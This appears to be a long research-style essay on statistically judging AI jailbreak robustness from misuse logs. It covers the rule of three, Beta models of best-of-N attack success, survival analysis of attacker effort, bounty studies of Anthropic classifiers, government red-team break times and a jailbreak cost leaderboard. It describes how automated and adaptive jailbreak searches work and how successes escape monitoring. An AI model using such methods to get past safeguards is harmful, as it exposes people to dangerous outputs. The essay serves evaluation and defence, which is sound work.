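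The opposite error can occur if the attacker succeeds on day 20 and does only ordinary work after day 60, because the log then contains no misuse. Consumer accounts often have a longer history, but a careful attacker can delete it or use temporary chats, so a user who leaves months of incriminating conversations in an account is probably not among the most skilled.

Companies keep flagged text for longer, so their old archives consist mainly of attacks they have already recognised. After the normal retention period, the company in the earlier invented example of 10,000 attempts may still have the 9,020 it recognised, but it will have deleted the other 980, including the 80 undetected successes. A new classifier could flag every attempt in the archive and still be unable to detect any of those 80.

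The newer privacy systems can reveal patterns that the original ZDR could not, but the developer seldom learns whether a flagged exchange was really misuse. Suppose a developer's software raises 1,000 alerts in a year, and customers report back on 400 of them and confirm 100 as misuse. If the developer knows nothing about the other 600, the number of real cases could be anywhere from 100 to 700. The 400 are unlikely to be typical, because customers may be quicker to report a stolen key than wrongdoing by their own staff.

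Labels for unflagged traffic are even scarcer. Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep a sample of requests as well as flagged content. If the sample is random, software could search it for attacks that the classifiers missed. But people are not allowed to read the sample, so OpenAI could not easily tell real attacks from the software's false alarms, which may outnumber them.

Outside researchers can check even less. They cannot apply their own definition of success or find out how much traffic the monitoring covered. Deletion makes some of these checks impossible even for an auditor with full access. Anthropic's September collection covers nine months, but an auditor who arrived on the day of publication to look for cases the company had missed would have found traffic subject to a 30-day deletion rule for only about the last month.

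Companies could make their figures easier to judge without releasing any conversations. They could publish the share of traffic under each retention arrangement, the number of alerts in each, and how many of those alerts someone investigated and confirmed. They could also let an independent auditor review a random sample before the deletion date and publish only the totals.

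## What does a long run of failed attempts show about the next one?

Suppose a company publishes a count of one million misuse attempts, all of which failed. The next attempt will almost certainly fail too. But a large service may face millions more, and how many of those will succeed depends on details that aren't in the count.

### The rule of three

In the simplest case, every attempt has the same chance of success, p, regardless of what happened to earlier ones. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A long run of failures would be very unlikely if p were large, so the run puts an upper limit on p. Statisticians often set this limit at the value of p for which the run would have had only a 5% chance:

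(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. After a million failed attempts, the upper limit on the success rate is 3 in a million, which would still allow 30 successes in the next ten million.

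Thirty is a pessimistic figure, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such upper limits as cautious estimates can backfire in later calculations. An analyst who started by treating every value of p as equally likely would expect about ten successes in the next ten million attempts, though there could be none. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies an exact version of this calculation to language models and notes that the lower limit is zero when no sample is harmful.

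The rule also assumes that the company would have noticed a success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before they interpret a count of zero. If the company recognises each success with probability s, the rule limits the rate of recognised successes, ps, and the limit on p itself is

p ≈ 3/(ns)

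If detection sensitivity is 20%, as in the earlier invented example, the limit after a million failures is five times higher, at 15 in a million, which would allow 150 successes in the next ten million attempts. At a sensitivity of 1%, it would allow 3,000. The company has to estimate sensitivity separately, for example with planted attacks.

Drug regulators face a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects from doctors and patients, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against calculating frequencies from such reports. For a side effect that never occurred in the trials, the guidance recommends applying the rule of three to the number of patients studied. A misuse log is more like the voluntary reports than the trials.

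A million attempts may also amount to far fewer than a million independent tests. If 2,000 people each send 500 slight variations of one request, and each person's variations either all work or all fail, the log contains only 2,000 independent results. The upper limit is then 3 in 2,000 people, or 0.15%.

The limit of 3/n holds for one kind of event that the analyst chose beforehand. If a company wants a limit that holds for 1,000 forbidden goals at once, after n failed attempts at each, a simple calculation gives about 10/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops methods for such cases, which also arise when engineers monitor many components that have never failed.

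### When some goals are harder than others

The same forbidden request can fail thousands of times and then succeed, because a model's answers vary from one try to the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some requests produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more tries. Even if each request had only a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, a service that received a million such requests a day would give about one harmful answer daily.

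To allow for these differences, we can give each goal its own chance of success per try, θ. For convenience, we assume that θ varies across goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, determine the average, α/(α + β). If α is small, many goals have a success chance close to zero.

A goal is still unbroken after N tries with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over all goals gives

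unbroken share = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) ÷ [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N, the two terms containing N are together close to N^−α, so

unbroken share ≈ C × N^−α, where C = Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)

The share of unbroken goals follows a power law, so every tenfold increase in tries multiplies it by the same factor, 10^−α. If all goals were equally hard, the share would shrink much faster, because each try would remove the same fraction of the remaining goals.

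The table compares the two cases. The middle column uses an invented distribution, Beta(0.5, 50), with an average success chance of about 1%. In the right-hand column, every goal's chance of success equals that average.

| Tries per goal | Unbroken, difficulty varies | Unbroken, all equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 91% |
| 100 | 58% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 7% | practically none |

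After ten tries, an analyst could not tell the two cases apart. After a thousand, they differ greatly, because in the varied case attackers have achieved the easy goals and mostly hard ones remain. The next try at one of these remaining goals has an expected success chance of about 1 in 2,100, roughly a twentieth of the original average. A long run of failures against one particular goal is therefore evidence that the goal is hard, although there is still a 28% chance that at least one of the next thousand tries will succeed.

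Missed successes make goals look harder than they are. If the company recognises only a fifth of successes, it would find about as many broken goals in 1,000 tries as it would in 200 tries with perfect detection. In the varied case, about 45% of goals would appear unbroken, twice the true share.

### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

An attacker can automate the search by sending many variants of one request and keeping any answer that works, a method researchers call best-of-N sampling. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the Beta model to predict the results of long searches from short ones.

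They tested 159 harmful requests with every combination of three automated attack methods, two models and two programs that judged whether an answer was harmful. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 tries per request. They then fitted the Beta model to a random 100 of these tries and predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries. The predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which assumes that each request's success rate in the first 100 tries is its true rate, was off by 12 points.

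The simpler method goes wrong because it gives a request that failed 100 times a zero chance of success on every later try. Anyone who takes a log of failed attempts as proof that those requests can never succeed makes the same mistake. The Beta model's worst prediction was for a combination in which the attack broke 89% of requests within 1,000 tries. The Beta model predicted 83%, and the simpler method predicted 67%.

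Ranking attacks by their single-try results can also be misleading. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one method succeeded less often than another on the first try but had broken more requests by the fifteenth. How quickly success grows with more tries depends on α, which ranged from 0.15 to 1.44 across the combinations. To halve the share of requests still unbroken, an attacker needs about 1.6 times as many tries when α is 1.44 and about 100 times as many when it is 0.15.

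These results depend on the judging programs. One attack on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 98% of requests within 1,000 tries according to one program and 88% according to the other. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that counting a single harmful verdict as a success gave rates 12 to 24 points higher than requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row. Long searches make the problem worse. If a program wrongly classifies one refusal in 1,000 as a success, it has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake in 1,000 refusals.

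Feng and colleagues also ran a test meant to resemble a provider's data, in which the number of tries differs between requests. They drew the number for each request at random, with an average of 50, and predicted the results of 200 tries on GPT-4.1-mini. The errors ranged from 0.3 to 5.8 points, compared with 8 to 20 for the simpler method. This is encouraging, but the number of tries in a real log would not be random. Skilled attackers may concentrate on the hardest goals, and undetected successes would be counted as failures.

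Another extension deals with traffic that is mostly harmless. If an attacker tries repeatedly for one goal and a share h of all N requests belongs to those tries, the chance that the goal is still unbroken is roughly

C × (hN)^−α

Only the number of harmful requests, hN, matters. If one in 10,000 requests is harmful, ten million requests count as 1,000 tries, and under the table's invented distribution the goal has a 78% chance of being achieved. Adding harmless requests to the total therefore doesn't strengthen a company's record.

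If the same 1,000 harmful requests were spread over randomly chosen goals, about ten would be expected to succeed, so at least one success would be almost certain. Feng and colleagues also give a formula for this case, but the printed version omits h and so treats every request as an attack. They derived both formulas mathematically and did not test either on real or simulated traffic.

The basic Beta model implies that every goal breaks eventually. Feng and colleagues therefore describe a version in which a share π of goals has zero chance of success, so the unbroken share levels off at π. A result at a single number of tries cannot distinguish the two versions. If 22% of goals are unbroken after 1,000 tries, the invented Beta distribution predicts 7% after 10,000, but the share would stay at 22% if those goals were impossible. Results at several smaller numbers of tries, or a longer search,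 would help distinguish them.

The Beta distribution passed the researchers' tests of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. The predictions underestimated attackers' success more often than they overestimated it, which is the more dangerous error. Both models are also far behind the current frontier. The study is good evidence that success chances vary widely between requests and that ignoring this variation produces bad forecasts, but its values of α should not be applied to newer models.

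### How close did the failures come?

A failed attempt is more informative if we know how likely it was to succeed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given request produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Two refused requests look identical in a log, although one may have had a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding and the other a 1 in a billion chance.

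As a service receives more requests, it becomes more likely that one of them has an unusually high elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues forecast this growth from a small sample:

1. They measure the elicitation probability, q, of each request in the sample.
2. They convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln q), which rises with q.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher.
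4. They extend the line to rarer requests, such as the top one in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, these values follow one of a few standard patterns as the sample grows.

In an invented example, the top one in 100 requests has a 10⁻⁶ chance of success and the top one in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in requests. The top one in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the top one in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A test with 1,000 requests would probably produce no successes, but it could still reveal a serious risk at 100,000.

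The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across all the settings, the forecast for the most effective request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, the forecast was that close 86% of the time. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

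A factor of ten is a wide margin, but even a rough forecast is more useful than knowing only that no attempt has succeeded yet. Most of the tests measured the chance of one specific answer or keyword, which takes less compute to calculate than the chance of any useful answer. In a smaller test with complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the best request would succeed more than half the time.

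An ordinary misuse log records whether each request failed but not its chance of success, which this method needs. A company could estimate that chance by rerunning each request many times, if it still has the text and the same version of the model. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage and updating forecasts while a model is in use.

The method assumes that future requests come from the same source as the sample. The researchers say they did not study what happens when this changes, and they acknowledge that attackers may adjust their requests to the model. Attackers who learn from failure, or a new group with better methods, could send requests far more effective than the line predicts.

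### The limits of failure-free operation

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft and railway software decades ago. Some critical aircraft systems had to have less than one catastrophic failure per 10⁹ hours of operation (about 114,000 years). In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what an observer could conclude from a period without failures.

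They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. For an observer who begins with no useful information, they calculated that after t₀ hours without failure the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is one half. To be equally confident of surviving 10⁹ hours, an observer would have to see 10⁹ hours without failure.

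The same formula applies to attempts if their chance of success is small and constant. After a million failures, the chance that the next million will all fail is 50%, and the chance that the next ten million will all fail is 9%. If the company recognises only a fifth of successes, the chance that the next million will all fail drops from 50% to about 17%.

An observer with good reasons to trust a system can be more optimistic, but most of that optimism comes from those reasons, not from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to conclude, after only 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. The observer must already have put that chance at about 46% before the test, so the test added only about four percentage points.

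Such prior confidence is hard to justify for AI models. Developers can cite refusal training, classifiers and red teaming, but skilled testers have repeatedly got past earlier safeguards. A long run of failed attacks is a good reason to stop believing that attacks often succeed, but it isn't enough to make someone who was mildly optimistic nearly certain that none ever will.

Littlewood and Strigini also warn that reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that no known method could convert a result from one environment to another. For a misuse log, the environment includes the people who attack the model and what they want from it.

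A change that fixes one fault may introduce a worse one, so evidence gathered before the change does not automatically apply afterward. Suppose a company updates its safeguards every week and records a million failed attempts over a year. Only about 19,000 of them tested the current version. Using those alone, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate of about 160 in a million, instead of 3 in a million. The older failures are still some evidence if the update was small, but the analyst has to argue that it did not weaken the safeguards.

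Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explain in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the 1993 paper's limit on what anyone can demonstrate about software depends on the system and the available evidence. They reject other writers' reading of it as a fixed number. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini write that the main doubt in such cases is whether the test reliably detects failures. AI companies are in much the same position, because they see many attempts but have limited ability to recognise the successful ones.

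### Can anyone refute a claim of robustness?

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that one successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because an attack may still come. He concludes that some common security claims are unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible evidence could prove them wrong.

Herley argues that security claims cannot be refuted only when they say that a defence is necessary, or that a system without it is insecure. A single successful attack can refute the claim that a defence is sufficient. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for 15 years without incident, but anyone who considers such passwords insecure can reply that the attack has not happened yet.

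A single successful jailbreak disproves the claim that a model cannot be jailbroken, and people have already disproved it for many models. Even a million failed attempts would be consistent with both that claim and the prediction that the model will be jailbroken, unless the prediction set a deadline that has passed.

A natural reply is that companies should make bounded claims, which state a rate, a period and a population of attackers. Herley's argument allows this, since he exempts predictions that specify an interval and recommends stating the conditions under which a claim would be wrong. Some conditions are too vague to help, such as his example of "a sufficiently motivated attacker", because a defender can always say that an unsuccessful attacker wasn't motivated enough.

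A long enough run of failed attempts can justify the claim that the chance of success is below a chosen tolerance. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) examines a rule that accepts this claim after enough consecutive failures. For a tolerance of 1%, the rule requires 299 failures. If the true chance is 1% or more, the rule wrongly accepts the claim at most 5% of the time. The same evidence never justifies the claim that the chance is zero.

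A false claim may still be hard to catch in practice. In an invented example, a company predicts that at most five in a million attempts from free accounts will succeed next month, and users of those accounts then make a million attempts. If the true rate is exactly five in a million, there is only a 3% chance of ten or more successes, so an auditor who found ten could reasonably reject the claim. If the true rate is ten in a million, twice the claimed rate, an auditor who recognised every success would reject the claim 54% of the time.

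With monitoring that detects 20% of successes, the auditor would expect to find one success if the claim were only just true, and would need to find about four to reject it. At the true rate of ten in a million, twice the claimed rate, the auditor would find that many only 14% of the time. If monitoring could not recognise any successes, the claim would be unfalsifiable in practice, however precisely the company had worded it.

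An upper limit on the success rate also applies only to attempts by people like those who were tested. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on Anthropic's two-stage classifier system without producing a universal jailbreak, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about five in a million for attempts like theirs. Expert red-teamers later succeeded. Their success does not refute the limit, because they were not part of the population it describes, but it does show that the limit was a poor guide to what experts could do.

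A company can define a population by account type, country or month, and fix that definition before the results come in. A claim about expert attackers would be more useful, but the log does not identify them, because an expert who has failed so far may look the same as a beginner.

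## How much effort lay behind the failures?

A script can send 100,000 copies of an old jailbreak in an afternoon, while a skilled team looking for a new one may send only a few hundred requests in a month. If both fail, nearly all the failures in the log come from the script, and those failures show only that one old jailbreak no longer works. To judge how strong an attack the model has withstood, an analyst needs to know how much effort the attackers put into their searches and when they gave up.

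### What a count of requests leaves out

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes a test of four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful goals. Attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way hardly ever worked. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive, meaning the attacking program used the results of earlier attempts to improve the next one. Later requests in an adaptive search are usually more likely to succeed than early ones, so 500 requests from one such search test a model harder than 500 unrelated requests that are only as good as the search's first.

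Attackers also share what they find, so once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, others can skip the search. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks includes a score for how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that requires months of specialist work gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise this score from zero to the maximum without any change to the model.

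Sending many requests takes little effort when the process is automated. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, responded when a model refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture. They used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it gave them a recipe. Nearly all of those prompts presumably failed, and in a log they could look like attempts by many different people.

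Attackers can also search for jailbreaks on a model they run privately, where the frontier company cannot log their attempts. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* reports that some jailbreaks researchers found on small open-weight models, which anyone can run, also worked on frontier systems.

### Hours, requests and money

It is natural to measure people's effort in hours and automated attacks in number of requests. Both can be converted to money and added together. For example, a hypothetical attacker works for 40 hours, worth $100 each, and sends 20,000 requests at two cents each. The total cost is $4,400, of which the requests account for only $400.

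A company can estimate hours from its log by dividing the day into short blocks and counting those in which a user was active. Someone who sends one request at 10:01 and another at 10:58 would count as active for ten minutes with five-minute blocks, but for an hour with one-hour blocks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* calibrates this estimate with a survey of participants and warns that self-reported hours may make the total too high. Without such a survey, the estimate would leave out time spent planning or working on other models.

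None of these units measures skill, so any figure for effort also needs a description of the kind of attacker. Ten hours of an expert's time may be a more serious test than 1,000 hours of beginners repeating one another's mistakes.

The company must also decide which requests belong to the same search. It could link accounts that share payment details, devices or a stolen access key, and group requests with the same goal into a campaign if no gap between them is longer than, say, two weeks. Suppose an attacker loses one account after eight hours and another after 12, then succeeds five hours into using a third. Counting by account gives two failed searches and one that succeeded in five hours, while counting by campaign gives a single search that succeeded after 25 hours. Linking accounts too broadly can overstate the effort, because 50 curious employees on one office network could look like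 a single persistent attacker.

Rules for deciding who counts as an attacker can also introduce bias. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, participants counted as active if they had made at least 15 requests and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. In the later study of four classifier systems, Cunningham and colleagues counted requests only from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused. This rule excluded people who had joined the programme for free access to the model, but in an ordinary misuse log it would also exclude attackers skilled enough to avoid most refusals.

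### Searches that stopped before they succeeded

An attacker who gives up after 20 hours has shown that success would have taken more than 20 hours, but not how much more. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Medical trials produce many of them, because some patients leave early and others are still alive when the trial ends. Survival analysis is the set of methods for handling such data.

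In a hypothetical example, ten attackers look for a universal jailbreak. Three succeed, after 10, 30 and 80 hours. The other seven give up after 5, 5, 15, 20, 40, 50 and 100 hours. The standard Kaplan-Meier method uses the number of attackers still searching at the time of each success.

| Time of success | Attackers still searching | Share of them who did not succeed then | Chance that a search this long fails |
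|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 8 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 30 hours | 5 | 4/5 | 70% |
| 80 hours | 2 | 1/2 | 35% |

Each figure in the last column is the figure above it multiplied by the new fraction. By this estimate, the median time to success is 80 hours, and an attacker who kept going that long would have a 65% chance of success. Three of the ten attackers succeeded, but reporting a 30% success rate would mean counting those who left after five hours as if they had searched to the end. The average time of the three successes, 40 hours, is also misleading because it leaves out everyone who searched for longer and found nothing.

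The estimate is very uncertain because there were so few attackers. The last step depends on two people, and the 65% has a standard error of about 26 percentage points.

The method also assumes that attackers who give up would have been as likely to succeed as those who continue. If attackers quit because they are making no progress, those who remain are more likely to succeed, and the estimate overstates how easily a typical attacker could break the system. Undetected successes make the system look harder to break, because an attacker who finds a jailbreak that the monitoring misses may seem to have given up. If the attacker recorded as giving up after 20 hours had actually succeeded, the estimated chance of success within 30 hours would be 42% instead of 30%.

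Survival analysis also requires a clear definition of success. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, while Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak. Depending on whose account they accept, analysts could record either a success within days or a search still in progress.

### Two studies with known effort

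Anthropic's two classifier studies come closest to published misuse logs in which the effort is roughly known. For the 2025 study, the company invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 took an active part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

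If every hour had the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak, the rule of three would put the rate at no more than about one per 1,600 hours. But the active participants spent only about 26 hours each on average. If finding one takes 200 hours of experience with the system, most of them stopped long before they had a realistic chance. The total hours are good evidence of what many people can do in a few days each, but much weaker evidence of what one team could do in months.

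The effort needed also depends on the goal. The hardest of the ten questions was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that a programming error had let the model continue for up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) after a classifier flagged the answer. Anthropic did not count this as a classifier failure, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers. But an attacker could exploit such an error in a deployed system too, so an estimate of the whole system's robustness should include it.

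The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which was far too strict for ordinary use. Anthropic then built a system with new rules, limited to chemical weapons, that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the new system blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The study's two main results describe different systems, since the 4,720 hours of human attack tested the prototype and not the system with the low refusal rate.

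Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 study compares four systems and gives the number of requests behind each count of high-risk vulnerabilities. The intervals below are calculated from those counts.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Requests | Rate per thousand | 95% interval | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
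| One large classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

The intervals treat discoveries as rare, independent events, whose number follows a Poisson distribution. If the average number of discoveries in a test of this size is λ, the chance of finding at most one is

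e^−λ (1 + λ)

This chance falls to 2.5% when λ is about 5.57, so the upper limit for the final version is 5.57 in 198,000 requests, or 0.028 per thousand. The lower limit is the rate at which the chance of finding one or more is 2.5%.

All four intervals include the range from 0.010 to 0.021, so the systems could all have the same rate. If they did, differences at least this large would arise roughly one time in four. Even the drop of nearly three-quarters in the measured rate from the first system to the last could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the three newer systems are an improvement as a group is somewhat stronger. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 requests, and if their rate were the same as the older system's, a result this favourable would occur only about 4% of the time. But the counts aren't enough to rank the three, and the final version's first place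 depends on a single discovery.

The uncertainty is larger than the intervals indicate. One person may send thousands of related requests, so the requests are not independent. Anthropic also changed the test conditions for the last two systems by raising the top reward to $35,000, giving participants sample questions with grading guides, and replacing four of the eight target questions. The higher reward and the guidance should have helped attackers, which would make the newer systems' results more impressive, but the new questions could have been easier or harder.

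Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final version in 1,736 hours, which is a strong record. The interval is again wide, and it includes an average of one per 310 hours. The total is much higher than the 30 hours the successful attacker needed because it includes the time of everyone who found nothing. Cunningham and colleagues' average discovery times, like the 40 hours in the invented example, cover only successful searches, so they are a poor basis for comparing systems.

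The count of 569,000 requests for the two-stage system does not include the work of the experts who found universal jailbreaks for it outside the bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues do not say how many hours that work took, so an analyst cannot add it to the total.

### How long do government experts need?

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the first model and more than seven hours on the second. A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

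However, the experts broke the first model with a jailbreak that was already public, and they had to invent a new one for the second. The 10 minutes don't include the time somebody else spent developing the public jailbreak. If that had taken five hours, the effort needed to find a working attack from scratch would have risen by less than half between the two models. The 40-fold figure still matters for an attacker who relies on public jailbreaks, who could break the first model almost immediately but would have to search for a new jailbreak to break the second.

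Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, calls time "a pretty rough metric" in the conference talk *State of Jailbreaks*. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects, so a single figure for a model can hide a 30-fold difference between subjects. Times also varied among recent models from different companies, with some taking about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

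The institute's experts needed about six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts in several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the updated safeguards worked.

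The searches took over seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026, but these times do not show that safeguards stood still. The tests covered different subjects, and each time comes from one search. The testers also improve. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, attackers respond with more sophisticated methods. If a team becomes twice as fast between two tests and needs six hours both times, the second system would have taken the team 12 hours at its original speed.

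In its December 2025 report, the institute said it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Fable 5 seems to have ended that run, at least in testing before its June 2026 launch, when the institute and outside testers found none in thousands of hours. This is a censored observation, because testing stopped before anyone found a universal jailbreak. It is still stronger evidence of robustness than a million failures by unknown users, because these testers had broken many earlier systems.

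### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measures effort in dollars. Its July 29 announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that two leading models each cost under $300 to break, while two others withstood the tests. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain the tests and the cost calculation in *AI Security Leaderboard*.

The researchers assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. These blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced red-teamer choose another 500. They tried a combination on all 72 requests in a subject only if it first passed two small tests. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of those requests. The subjects were chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear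 weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The number of attempts can be a poor measure of effort, as the expert's choices show. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one subject, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's combinations were therefore about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal in at least one subject on Grok, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini.

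An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten that differ by a few words are hardly better than one. Timm and colleagues therefore also calculate what a careful attacker would expect to spend before finding a jailbreak:

cost = price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried × redundancy factor

The attacker tries each combination on eight requests and discards it if fewer than half succeed. A combination that passes gets a full test of 103 requests, including the first eight. In an invented example, a request costs two cents, a tenth of combinations pass the first test, and one in 50 is universal. The attacker sends an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per combination and tries about 50 combinations, which costs $17.50 in total. The redundancy factor is 1 if the working jailbreaks are all different and rises as they overlap. If it is 2, the estimate doubles to $35.

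By this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the subject, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. An attacker who skips the first test and runs every combination through the full one would pay roughly five to eleven times as much. The cost depends heavily on how well the attacker plans, but the models ranked in the same order by cost under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

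For searches that found nothing, the rule of three gives a lower bound of $14,200. Timm and colleagues interpret this as 95% confidence that an attacker will have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. That claim is too strong, because the calculation limits only how common universal jailbreaks are among random combinations of these building blocks. An expert with different methods may find one for much less. Even among attackers who search at random, about one in 20 will succeed for around $700 or less if the expected cost is exactly $14,200.

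The ranking of Grok below Gemini is well supported, because the gap between 63 and 18 successes in 1,000 is unlikely to be due to chance. The leaderboard cannot rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, because both have the same lower bound in every subject. Some grading errors probably remain. People who checked a sample of the results found that the automated graders had missed about 24% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the number of jailbreaks found is, if anything, too low.

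A more serious limitation is that the leaderboard excludes adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues left them out because of their cost, but acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. None of the leaderboard's 1,500 combinations produced a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, although earlier in 2026 the government experts had broken it in six hours. OpenAI's updates may explain part of the difference, but an expert who designs an attack for one system is also a much harder test than a fixed list of attacks.

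Results can also differ because testers examine different layers of defence. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks but had a perfect record on the leaderboard. OpenAI's figure seems to measure the model's own refusals, whereas Timm and colleagues used different attacks and targeted the whole service, including its safeguard classifiers. Both results are compatible with a model that is fairly easy to jailbreak but is protected by classifiers that are hard to evade.

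### Attacks of a kind nobody has seen

A company may want to know how often attackers will come up with something new. The mathematician I. J. Good published a simple estimate in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. Biologists use it to judge how many of the animals in an area belong to species missing from their sample. The chance that the next observation belongs to a new type is approximately

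number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

Suppose a company sorts 10,000 attacks into types and finds 25 types that occur only once. The estimated chance that the next attack is of a new type is 25 in 10,000, or 0.25%. This estimate treats each of the 10,000 attacks as equally likely to have come last. The last attack would have been of a new type only if its type appeared nowhere else in the log, and 25 attacks meet that condition. If attackers continue as before, the next 1,000 attacks should include two or three of new types.

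The estimated chance that the next attack is of a new type is useful because safeguards trained on known attacks are more likely to fail against unfamiliar ones. It is not the chance that the next attack succeeds, since most new types may fail too. The estimate also depends on how finely the company divides attacks into types. If every difference in wording creates a new type, nearly all types occur once and the estimate approaches 100%. If the company uses only ten broad families, each may occur more than once, which would make the estimate zero.

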